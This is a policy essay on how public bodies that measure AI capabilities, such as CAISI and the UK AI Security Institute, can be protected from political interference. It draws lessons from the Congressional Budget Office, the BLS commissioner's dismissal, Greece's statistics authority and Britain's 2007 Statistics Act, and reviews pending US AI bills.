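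Security agencies know most about the attacks that evaluators try to simulate and are used to guarding secrets, but they are also used to keeping results from the public. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a bill that tries to reduce this secrecy. The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The board would determine what caused major incidents, but it could not regulate anyone, and nobody would face legal liability because of its findings. Companies would therefore have less reason to hide evidence. However, investigating an incident after the damage is done does not replace testing what a model can do beforehand.

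### Two offices built for both parties

In the early 1970s, a Democratic Congress did not want to depend on President Nixon's administration for expert advice, so it created the Office of Technology Assessment, which closed in 1995, and the Congressional Budget Office, which still operates.

The Congressional Budget Office, created in 1974, estimates what legislation will cost. The Speaker of the House and the Senate's president pro tempore choose its director for a four-year term and are legally required to disregard party. Either chamber can remove the director by a vote. These rules formally give the majority party a good deal of control. The office protects itself partly by never recommending policy.

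Its directors have also published estimates that hurt the party that chose them. In 1994 Robert Reischauer, chosen by Democratic leaders, reported that President Clinton's health plan would increase the deficit in its early years, although the White House had promised a reduction. In 2017 Keith Hall, chosen by Republican leaders, reported that a Republican health bill would leave 24 million more people uninsured within a decade.

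Politicians can still get round the Congressional Budget Office. In 2025, Senate Republicans wanted to extend expiring tax cuts. The office's usual method estimated that the bill would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. They chose a different baseline, which counted continuing the tax cuts as costing nothing. The two sides disagreed about the baseline, but both kept using the office's calculations.

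The Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972, looked better protected. It advised committees on technical subjects such as missile defence and energy. Its board had twelve members of Congress, six from each chamber and six from each party, and the board appointed the director. The office cost about $22 million a year. Republicans stopped its funding after taking control of both chambers in 1995, and it shut that September, although the law that created it is still in force.

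In its first years, the congressional Office of Technology Assessment had a reputation as a tool of Senator Edward Kennedy, its board's first chairman. It then became carefully neutral, and the political scientist Bruce Bimber thinks Congress itself drove the change (*The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, 1996). A presidential adviser can survive by pleasing one person, but the office served many committees with opposed interests, so siding with one would have lost it the support of the others.

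Bimber attributes the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment mainly to politics other than bias. The new Republican majority had promised to shrink government, starting with Congress's own budget, and the office was small enough that few members would miss it. Its reports took a year or more and set out options without choosing between them. Most of the committee chairmen who had commissioned them were Democrats who had just lost their posts. Some conservatives still resented the office's sceptical studies of President Reagan's missile defence plan, but a Republican, Amo Houghton, led the attempt to save it.

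The Office of Technology Assessment, whose board was balanced between the parties, was closed, while the Congressional Budget Office, whose director the majority picks, survived. This is probably because Congress needs the budget office every week. Its rules call for a cost estimate on nearly every bill that a committee approves, so if it closed the office, it would have to find someone else to produce the estimates. Congress didn't need a technology assessment before a vote. A founder who wants an AI measurement body to outlast a change of government should worry less about who sits on its board than about which routine decisions can't be made without its results.

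### What Congress has proposed

Congress has never passed a law setting up CAISI, which leaves the Commerce Department free to reshape it. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, has led the attempt to give it a legal basis. According to MeriTalk, he argued that it is unhealthy for every administration to start a new agency, because the work needs continuity. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported him but wanted CAISI to concentrate on writing standards, which NIST has long done well. Standards would help, but a series of measurements also requires somebody to run comparable tests year after year.

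Two Democratic and two Republican senators reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026. According to MeriTalk, it would put CAISI into law, along with voluntary standards and new ways of testing AI. A committee approved an earlier version in 2024, but it went no further.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a much larger draft bill, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. Roll Call, which covers Congress, reported that the bill would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, plus fees from licensing private verifiers. CAISI's authorities would then end, which would make it hard to keep a record of change over time. Authorisation only permits the funding, so Congress would still have to vote the money separately. For 2026 it voted no more than $10 million.

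The draft also barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models. Unions and consumer groups quickly scrutinised this ban. Hendrix (2026) reported in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the co-chairs of a House AI commission, including the Democrat Ted Lieu, refused to treat the draft as a basis for discussion.

It was then split into 11 bills. The one on CAISI, the AI Security and Innovation Act, passed the House science committee unanimously, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It authorises $20 million a year until 2032. Obernolte called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. Under the text before the House Science Committee (2026), the Commerce Secretary would appoint the center's director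 through an under secretary. According to a summary by the tracking service PolicyRisk, the center would get no new power to regulate and could hire up to 15 technical experts under special pay rules.

The unanimous vote was for a small body without powers, and the fight over state laws had moved to another bill. Even so, the vote suggests that both parties can accept public measurement of AI when it does not commit them to a position on regulation. Anyone founding such a body should therefore keep measurement and regulation in separate bills.

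**Compulsory tests by the Energy Department.** The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would give testers far more power. It covers any system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to join an Energy Department testing programme and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone who deployed a covered system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

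The department runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories and knows how to keep tests secret, so the bill would have the programme offer classified testing. Developers would receive a report on their own systems, and Congress would receive a plan for permanent oversight, based on the results and updated yearly. This could help a committee whose members all see the same evidence, but the public might see very little of it. The programme would also have to propose policies for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Marsh would be unlikely to accept a risk score from officials who also had to draw up options for taking over the industry.

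**Private verifiers.** The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also by Obernolte and Trahan, would require the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire an independent verification organisation. A new under secretary, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, would license the verifiers. They would see unredacted records and report to the government at least every six months, and each report would have to describe any limits on their access.

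The developer chooses and pays its own verifier, so Reed would ask why a firm paid by Anthropic should judge Anthropic. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade the mortgage securities they were selling, and many securities with top grades failed. To guard against this conflict of interest, the bill requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding. They can lose their licence if a model they verified proves inadequately protected, unless they had identified the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office adds a yearly report to Congress on the verifiers' independence by the head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Another proposal would avoid the payment problem by giving the work to federally funded research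 centres.

Fathom, an organisation that promotes this model, argues that AI changes too fast for Congress to write a fixed test into law. It proposes letting licensed verifiers compete and improve their methods. That may produce better safety checks, but it would make an official record harder to build. Two verifiers using different methods could produce results that nobody can compare, as happened over the Kings River.

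Verifiers would also answer a different question, which is whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Congress set a similar test for flood-control projects in 1936, but a model's benefits and dangers are much harder to estimate than a dam's. Two people could agree on all of a model's hacking scores and still disagree about whether the precautions are good enough.

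**A licensing department.** Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who leads the House progressives, want a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would submit plans to the department before building a system and need its approval before releasing one. Advanced AI development would stop until the department had written its rules, with scientific advice from a new board. The bill would ban superintelligence and systems with its "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions.

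Someone would have to measure those characteristics, and a positive result could end a product worth billions. The same department would then measure, write the rules and grant permission, so a developer that lost its case would have strong reason to attack the measurement.

| Proposal | Who would test or check | Who pays | Must developers cooperate? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
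| Future of AI Innovation Act | CAISI, within NIST | Congress | No, its standards are voluntary | Introduced in the Senate in February 2026, not passed |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | CAISI, with a director from the Commerce Department, and licensed verifiers | Congress, up to $100 million a year, plus licence fees | Large developers must hire a verifier | Split into 11 bills |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI, with a director whom the Commerce Secretary appoints | Congress, up to $20 million a year | No | Through committee in June 2026, not passed |
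| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | The Energy Department, under its secretary | Congress, with no sum in the bill | Yes, or pay at least $1 million a day | Sent to committee in September 2025, not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers, under a licence from the Commerce Department | Developers | Yes, the largest must hire a verifier | In committee since July 2026, under revision |
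| Sanders and Casar bill | A new department, whose head the President would normally nominate | Congress | Yes, they need approval to release a system | Announced in September 2026, not passed |

The elections of November 2026 changed the prospects of all six. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), none of the 11 bills from the June draft had reached the House floor by mid-September, when Obernolte told a conference that Congress might combine them for a vote in December. In late November he still hoped to finish before the new Congress met, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы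 в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and that Obernolte has not signed on. If she goes ahead without him, verification will next be proposed in a Democratic bill.

Other members of Congress are still seeking support from both parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents a proposal by two Democrats and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy for safety rules with outside checks, though they have yet to publish a bill. Anthropic has also sent Congress a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes as relying on outside evaluators who register with the Commerce Department.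 Companies and safety campaigners can both support outside evaluation, but some campaigners will be suspicious of a draft written by a developer.

Divided government may help anyone trying to found an evaluation agency, because neither party can create one alone and so each would have a share in it. Democrats will control the funding for the next two years, while a Republican administration will appoint the officials and can veto the law.

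### Panels that assess evidence without running tests

An international panel avoids the question of access by leaving the testing to others. Its members read the published research and report what it supports. This is much cheaper than testing, and it gives citizens the clear account of where experts agree that Anderson thought they needed.

The *International AI Safety Report* is the best-known example. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contribute, with advice from a panel nominated by some 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. It makes no policy recommendations. Marsh could still object that Bengio is one of the most prominent people warning about AI, and that UK AISI houses the secretariat.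 Where the report only cites UK AISI's tests, it adds no evidence that their results are correct.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a wider political base. The General Assembly created it in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposes its 40 members and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country. They serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and are to summarize the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments in February 2026. In September, Roll Call reported, President Trump again told the Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. An American politician who cited the panel to a Trump supporter would probably fail to persuade them.

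A panel of scientists who review the literature cannot fill gaps in the evidence. If developers have not shown anyone how a new model performs on hacking tasks, the panel will not find out, so it needs bodies like CAISI to publish test results first. A panel is most useful when several national bodies publish conflicting results, because its members can explain the disagreement without having produced any of the results themselves.

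### Governments that promote and buy AI

Some people would keep governments out of measurement altogether because governments want AI to succeed. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, exists to help American business. The stated purpose of the U.S. House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) is "to ensure continued United States leadership" in both developing and evaluating AI. Governments are also large customers of AI developers. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded four of them contracts worth up to $200 million each.

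Recent events have strengthened the objection. The Commerce Department also decides which Chinese companies may buy advanced American AI chips, and Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced his decisions. The investigation alone doesn't show that they did, but most of the bills that would give CAISI or the verifiers a legal basis let the Commerce Secretary choose who runs or licenses them. CAISI has a good national security reason to test DeepSeek's Chinese models, but a department that only wanted to promote American models would publish the same studies.

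The objection is weaker when it concerns government's role as a buyer of AI. A ministry that pays for a model wants to know whether it works, and loses money if a test overstates what the model can do. Government's role in promoting AI is the greater danger, and governments have dealt with this kind of conflict before. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until critics persuaded Congress that it could not do both well. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave the two jobs to separate agencies.

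Leaving the work to developers or nonprofits would not remove the conflict either, since each has interests of its own. Governments also publish unemployment figures that can lose them elections, and opponents use those figures because the people who produce them do not work for the ministers who will have to defend them. The objection is therefore a good reason to separate the measurers from the promoters, but not to do without public measurers. The CAISI bill does little to separate them. According to PolicyRisk, it would let the Commerce Secretary study whether the center should move, but only to another part of the Commerce Department.

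## Protecting the measurers from the government they serve

A government that dislikes a figure can put pressure on the people who produce it without changing the figure. It can dismiss the head of the measuring body, or leave the post empty so that nobody has the authority to refuse a request. It can make the staff report to officials who care how the results look. It can also cut the body's funding and then complain about the quality of its work. Official statisticians have faced all of these tactics, and the usual safeguards come from their experience.

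| What a government does | Safeguard | How a failure would show from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Dismisses the head | A fixed term, with dismissal only for causes the law lists, such as misconduct | The head leaves early, and the government gives no reason that fits the list |
| Leaves the post empty | A deadline for naming a successor, and a career deputy who takes over meanwhile | The deadline passes, or a political appointee becomes acting head |
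| Moves the reporting line | A law that lets the head alone decide methods, content and release dates | Staff answer to a new office, or reports come out late or not at all |
| Cuts staff or budget | Money that the legislature votes separately, for several years at a time | The body runs fewer tests, uses smaller samples or drops a series |

These signs are easier to spot at a statistical office than at an AI evaluator. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics announces the dates of its jobs reports well in advance, so a missing report would make the news within an hour. CAISI has no such timetable. Its public reports stopped in June 2026, and Congress began asking why in August, according to ABC News.

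### The dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that American employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its estimates for May and June by 258,000 in total. Hours later President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. He claimed she had faked job numbers before the 2024 election to help Kamala Harris, and that the new figures were "RIGGED" to make him and other Republicans look bad.

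As evidence he cited two earlier corrections that had lowered the job count by about 818,000 and 112,000. But the bureau had published both before election day, and both made the economy under President Biden look worse. A commissioner faking figures to help Harris would have delayed them until after the election.

McEntarfer had served about a year and a half of a four-year term. The term didn't protect her, because the law lets the president remove a commissioner early and doesn't limit the reasons. Congress could limit them, but the courts might not uphold the change. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down a similar protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A body that only measures has a better case than a regulator because it gives nobody orders, but its founders can't count on winning.

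The president's critics and supporters could agree that the bureau had problems. A White House spokesperson complained to Straight Arrow, a news site, of unreliable data and massive revisions, and the revisions of 1 August were large. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) ranks them 28th largest among 482 since 1985. Fewer people and businesses now answer the bureau's surveys, and many businesses answer late, so the first estimates are based on incomplete responses. The bureau has also lost a fifth of its purchasing power since 2009 and a fifth of its staff in the sixteen months to May 2026. These problems are fair reasons to doubt a first estimate, but they don't suggest fraud.

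Nobody has produced evidence of manipulation. The commissioner is the bureau's only presidential appointee and takes no part in collecting or processing the data. Career statisticians do that by preset methods, so McEntarfer would have needed many accomplices to rig the figures. Two former commissioners, one appointed by George W. Bush and the other by Barack Obama, told Straight Arrow that the bureau had never rigged its data. They expected that tampering would lead to a staff revolt or mass resignations. A group of former officials and experienced users also watches the figures for anything odd.

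The most telling witness was Brett Matsumoto, Trump's own nominee for the job and an economist on leave from the bureau to work at the White House. He told a Senate committee in June 2026 that he knew of no fabricated data from his time at the bureau. Dnews, a Greek news site, reported that he gave technical reasons for the large revisions and promised to publish what the career staff produced, even under pressure. He avoided commenting directly on the president's charge, but he was still contradicting the man who had nominated him. Testimony against one's own interest deserves extra weight, as the sophisticated Danish voters understood.

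The dismissal still made the post more partisan. The Senate had confirmed McEntarfer by 86 votes to 8. 93.5 The Lloyd reported that the committee approved Matsumoto by 12 to 11, with every Democrat voting against him.

McEntarfer's dismissal does not seem to have compromised the bureau's figures. Career staff controlled the content, and that evidently protected the figures better than the fixed term protected the commissioner. William Wiatrowski, a longtime deputy, ran the bureau for the year it had no commissioner, and it kept publishing bad news, including months of job losses. The reporter Lucia Mutikani noted that in August 2026, hours before the full Senate confirmed Matsumoto, the bureau announced its largest downward revisions since the ones that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal.

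Much of the public would not know that. Brookings' *Restoring trust in economic statistics* cites survey panels in which the share of Americans who considered federal statistics generally accurate fell from 40% in June 2025 to 32% in September. About 80% of people who had used the statistics trusted them throughout. The surveys can't show that the dismissal caused the fall, since trust in American government had been declining for years. But an accusation of fraud probably damages trust most among people who have never used the data and have only the accusation to judge it by.

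### What the dismissal cost

Bloom and colleagues tried to calculate the cost of the damage. They estimate that trust in the bureau's figures is worth about $25 for every dollar of its budget, and the bureau's defenders now quote that number.

The calculation starts from the Economic Policy Uncertainty Index, which tracks the share of American newspaper articles with terms related to uncertainty about economic policy. The index averaged 251.2 in the week before the dismissal and 378.0 in the week that began with it, a rise of 126.8 points. This method, called an event study, treats the change around an event as a first measure of its effect.

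The economists tried to separate the effect of the dismissal from that of other events that week. They subtracted 8.4 points for the revisions of 1 August, based on how the index had moved after earlier revisions of various sizes, which left a rise of 118.4 points. Then they searched Google News for articles from the same week. Of the 253 that mentioned "uncertainty", 47 (18.6%) also mentioned McEntarfer or the bureau, so the economists attributed the same share of the remaining rise, or 22.0 points, to the dismissal.

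To get from newspaper articles to output, they borrowed an estimate that Bloom had published with Scott Baker and Steven Davis in 2016. It associates a 90-point rise in the monthly index with a 1.1% fall in industrial production. The new paper assumes that GDP falls by the same percentage, scales the effect down to 22.0 points, and multiplies by 12/52 because the measured rise lasted a week instead of a month:

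22.0/90 × 1.1% × 12/52 × $31,098 billion ≈ $19.3 billion

The bureau's budget was $704 million. The loss comes to about 27 times that, which the paper rounds to $25 per dollar.

The weakest step is the attempt to separate the effect of McEntarfer's dismissal from that of other news. The poor jobs figures came out at 8:30 that morning, and at 3:30 in the afternoon a Federal Reserve governor, Adriana Kugler, announced her resignation. The evening before, Trump had ordered new tariffs on dozens of countries. An article that mentions both "uncertainty" and the bureau may be about weak hiring rather than trust in data. The paper's upper estimate compares the number of articles that name McEntarfer with the number that name Kugler. On that measure, McEntarfer's share is 70% and the loss is $73 billion. Because changing the search terms almost quadruples the estimate, the $19.3 billion can only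 be a rough guess.

The step from the index to output is little better supported. It relies on a past association between the index and production, and the paper offers no evidence that any firm changed its plans because of the dismissal. Factory output usually swings more than GDP, so applying the same percentage to both probably overstates the loss. The formula also uses a full year's GDP, which makes sense only if a week of worrying headlines depresses output for a year. The economists reply that doubts about the data will outlast the headlines, and that some research and training projects will never be revived once they are dropped. They consider their estimate conservative, partly because it leaves out most uses of the bureau's figures.

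A reader applying Goldman's tests would also notice that Erica Groshen is the former commissioner whom Obama appointed, and that McEntarfer commented on the paper. The paper has not been peer reviewed, but all its data and arithmetic are public, so a sceptic can redo the calculation with other assumptions.

The $25 figure compares the cost of one episode with a year's spending, so it does not measure the return on a bigger budget. Congress could have doubled the spending without preventing the episode. The study makes it plausible that a president can do expensive damage by accusing statisticians of fraud, because the Federal Reserve uses their figures to set interest rates and companies use them to plan investments. Few people yet use AI capability scores for such decisions, so markets would hardly react if a government dismissed the head of an AI evaluation body. The government could therefore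 interfere with much milder consequences for itself.

### A statistician on trial in Greece

In Greece the official figures had been false. In October 2009 a new government announced that the year's budget deficit would be about 12.5% of GDP, up from an official forecast of 3.7% weeks earlier. In a January 2010 report, the European Commission blamed political pressure as well as poor methods. The Greek parliament set up an independent statistical authority, ELSTAT, and in August 2010 Andreas Georgiou, who had spent two decades at the International Monetary Fund, became its head.

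That November, ELSTAT put the 2009 deficit at 15.4% of GDP. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, accepted the figure without the reservations it had attached to earlier Greek data, and kept accepting ELSTAT's deficit figures throughout Georgiou's five-year term.

In 2011 a member of ELSTAT's board accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit to justify the spending cuts that came with Greece's bailout. The accusation had supporters on both sides of Greek politics. New Democracy had governed until October 2009 and did not want the blame for an even larger deficit, while the left-wing Syriza opposed the cuts. In 2013 prosecutors charged him with a felony punishable by up to life in prison. Judges dismissed the case more than once, and higher courts revived it, until it collapsed in 2019.

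In 2017 a court convicted him on a lesser charge, breach of duty, and gave him a suspended two-year sentence because he had sent the deficit figures to Eurostat without first putting them to a vote of ELSTAT's board. But the European Statistics Code of Practice gives the head of a statistical office sole responsibility for methods and for the content and timing of releases, so the court had convicted him for using the independence the code was meant to give him. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the proceedings had been unfair because Greece's highest court had never dealt with his request that it ask the EU's own court about the code.

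Georgiou completed a fixed term in a legally independent office and had the approval of an outside authority. These safeguards protected his figures, which Eurostat and Greece's lenders kept using, but did little to protect him from prosecution. Anyone asked to run a statistical office in a divided country will know about his case, and may decline the job or avoid producing figures that could get them prosecuted.

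A founder should therefore write the head's control of content into national law, where a domestic court can't overlook it, and have the state pay for the legal defence of staff who made professional decisions in good faith. Georgiou also lost a civil case that a former official brought over a press release defending the new figures. AI evaluators may need this protection more than statisticians do, because a developer with a product to sell has far more money for lawyers than a former official.

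### Britain's 2007 Act

Public confidence in Britain's official statistics declined over decades rather than because of a single scandal. This was partly because Conservative governments changed how they counted the unemployed some thirty times after 1979, usually in ways that lowered the total. Each change might have had a good explanation, but after so many, few people were willing to listen. In a 2005 survey by the Office for National Statistics, only 17% of the public believed that official figures were free of political interference. That autumn Gordon Brown, the Labour chancellor, promised to make the office independent by law.

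The Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 moved the Office for National Statistics from ministers' control to a new UK Statistics Authority, which answers to Parliament. Most of the authority's board members come from outside the organisation. Under the Act, the authority also writes a code of practice for official statistics across government and checks whether departments' figures comply with it.

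The authority can object publicly when politicians misuse figures, and it has done so with both Labour and the Conservatives. In 2008 its chair, Michael Scholar, rebuked Labour prime minister Gordon Brown's office for releasing selected knife-crime figures before statisticians had finished checking them. In 2017 a later chair, David Norgrove, wrote to the Conservative foreign secretary, Boris Johnson, about his claim that leaving the EU would free £350 million a week. Neither letter changed government policy, but each party's opponents have seen the authority embarrass that party, which is more persuasive than a promise of neutrality.

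Independence has not made the figures reliable. By October 2023, so few households were answering the Labour Force Survey that the Office for National Statistics suspended its usual unemployment estimates. This was a worse failure than anything at the American bureau in August 2025, but critics mostly blamed the office's managers and the shrinking sample, and hardly anyone accused ministers of rigging the numbers. That may be partly because of the Act, and partly because the prime minister at the time never suggested that statisticians were plotting against him.

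### CAISI without a statute

CAISI has almost none of these protections. While the bills to put it into law wait in Congress, its director has no fixed term.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the center. The White House removed him four days into his tenure, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The department, however, said Burns was still going through the paperwork when it picked Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns was removed because the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, with which it was then in dispute.

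Marsh could reasonably have objected that Burns would be testing his former employers' models. But a government can deal with such a conflict before it appoints anyone, by publishing a rule on how recently a director may have worked for a developer and which tests the director must stay out of. If the White House instead removes a director after the appointment, during a quarrel with his old company, his successors will learn that the job depends on which companies it is quarrelling with.

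Fall resigned in July, after three months. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reported that the administration had given no reason, though *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) quoted an official as saying that everyone had understood the appointment as temporary. Arvind Raman, a presidential appointee and the director of NIST, became acting head of CAISI and was still doing both jobs in November. At the Bureau of Labor Statistics, by contrast, a career deputy had filled the vacancy.

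CAISI's budget has stayed at $10 million a year since fiscal 2024, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer reports that the center also has a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, which brings this year's total to about $15 million. A flat budget effectively shrinks as the number of models grows and the people able to test them can earn far more at the companies that make them. But it doesn't look like punishment, since Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the center could use more money.

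The reporting line is more worrying. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited Cairncross to help manage the center. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the White House arrangement had begun as a request to report informally.

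Both stories rely on anonymous sources, and nobody has shown that the White House altered a result. But an informal arrangement is a poor one even if everyone behaves well, because a habit of telephoning the White House first leaves no document that Congress can ask for, as a formal order would. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* named Cairncross, one of CAISI's new managers, as one of the officials who had earlier told it to stop publishing.

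### The case for being close to power

Supporters of the move argue that being nearer the president would give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because CAISI had gained little from keeping its distance. In June 2026 the administration blocked Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, for nearly three weeks on national security grounds. CAISI appears to have tested the technology days beforehand, but Transformer found that the results had little effect on the decision, which the president's advisers argued over among themselves. In July, NDTV reported, the White House left the center out of Gold Eagle, its new program for coordinating reports of software weaknesses. A White House official told The Information that CAISI's leaders were being brought closer because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

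Being useful also helps a government body survive, as it has helped the Congressional Budget Office. Later administrations would find it hard to close CAISI if the president's staff needed its results to make decisions about new models.

A private adviser needs the president's attention, but a public record has to be one that even his opponents believe he couldn't have changed. American economic policy separates the two roles. The Council of Economic Advisers works for the president and sees the jobs figures the day before everyone else, but it has no say in their content. CAISI could brief the White House on the same terms, sending its results once they are final and leaving their content to its director.

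The promise of funding is also weaker than it sounds, because Congress sets the budget. Its new Democratic majorities may give less money to a center that looks like part of Trump's staff than to one that both parties regard as their own.

### UK AISI inside a ministry

Legally, UK AISI is no safer. No Act of Parliament created it, and it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology rather than a separate legal entity. Ministers have renamed it and could merge or close it just as easily.

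UK AISI also has very close ties to the top of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. Transformer estimates that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI and believes that such links have made it more influential across government. Developers seem to find it useful. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found.

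So a body can be close to the head of government and still do good work and publish some of it. Britain's civil service conventions probably help, since ministers don't normally hire and fire individual officials. The institute has also been lucky in its ministers. The Conservatives founded it, Labour kept it, and neither party has yet had to defend itself against a score the institute produced.

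That luck could end. When Burnham read the institute's letter to a parliamentary committee, he was using a warning from a body whose chief technology officer, Leung, also advises him. The warning may well be right, but Marsh can ask whether the institute was informing the prime minister or supplying him with an argument, and he can't tell from the organisation chart. Leung could resolve this by giving up one of the two jobs, or the institute could keep her away from the scores it publishes.

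The 2007 Act already offers a stronger protection. It defines official statistics broadly enough to include those that a government department produces, but UK AISI publishes its scores as research. The department could choose a few regular series, such as success rates on the hacking tasks, and publish them under the statistics code. Its chief statistician would then decide their content and timing, and the UK Statistics Authority could inspect the methods and complain publicly if a minister misused the results. The institute could still write to the prime minister, but it would have to set release dates in advance and explain its methods to outside inspectors, including for the tasks it now keeps secret.

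## Defining what is measured and producing the number

Even when the law protects statisticians well, someone has to decide what to count, and that decision can settle a political argument before any data are collected. Throughout the 1980s, British politicians argued about whether unemployment was falling. Both sides started from the same official monthly total, but the government could change who was counted in it.

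Until October 1982 the unemployment total covered people who had registered for work at a jobcentre or careers office. Ministers then made registration voluntary and counted people claiming unemployment benefits instead, which lowered the total by about 190,000. Many of those no longer counted were married women who wanted a job but had no right to benefit. From 1983, men of 60 and over no longer had to sign on as unemployed to keep their entitlements, and roughly 160,000 of them left the count. In 1986 ministers added the self-employed and the armed forces to the workforce figure used to calculate the unemployment rate. This lowered the rate by more than a percentage point without changing the number of people out of work. In 1988 most 16- and 17-year-olds lost their right to benefit and were no longer counted.

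These changes had administrative reasons. Benefit offices already knew who was claiming, for example, so counting claimants was cheaper than keeping a separate register. But any minister who tightened the benefit rules would now also lower the unemployment figure. The Unemployment Unit, a campaign group, kept calculating the total the old way, and its figure was higher by hundreds of thousands. The government and its opponents no longer shared a figure, since opponents could quote the Unit while ministers quoted their own department.

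The Labour Force Survey already used a better definition. Its interviewers asked a sample of households about work, and statisticians counted people as unemployed if they had no job, had looked for one in the past four weeks and could start within two weeks. Benefit rules did not affect the figure. Unemployment also fell steeply by this measure in the late 1980s, so the Conservatives' main claim was true, but they had made it hard to believe. In 1998 a Labour government adopted the survey as its headline measure, although its figure was several hundred thousand higher than the claimant count. Officials still publish the number of claimants, which is the right figure for planning the benefits budget.

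Politicians have a similar argument about how far Chinese AI developers trail American ones. Suppose Reed proposes that every frontier model should undergo three months of official testing before release, and Marsh replies that the delay would let China take the lead. If Chinese developers are eight months behind, American developers would probably keep their lead despite Reed's tests. If they are two months behind, Marsh has a strong case. In the spring of 2026, both estimates were available for the same Chinese model.

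### What an AI figure can express

The simplest measure of AI capability is a success rate, such as the 50% that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported for apprentice-level hacking tasks. Its meaning depends on how the tasks are labelled as well as how many the model completes. In the summary of its trends report, AISI describes apprentice-level tasks as needing less than a year's experience, but in the glossary it defines an apprentice as someone with one to three years. In 2025, AISI also reported the first model to complete any expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years' experience. A single completed task would be enough to support that claim, so it is much weaker than the apprentice figure.

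Some success rates are reported relative to people's. The institute found that the best models beat its expert baseline on biology questions by up to 60%. The experts, most of whom had PhDs, scored 38%, so the best model scored about 61% (38% × 1.6). A reader who added the two percentages would wrongly conclude that it scored 98%.

Evaluators can instead report the length of the tasks a model can complete. They estimate how long each task would take a human expert, then find the length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR developed the method, and the institute applied it to hacking. The length rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. Most people know roughly how much work an hour allows, so this figure is easier to grasp than a score on an unfamiliar test. But the institute relied on experts' estimates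 of the times, and a 50% success rate is lower than an employer would accept from a person doing the same tasks.

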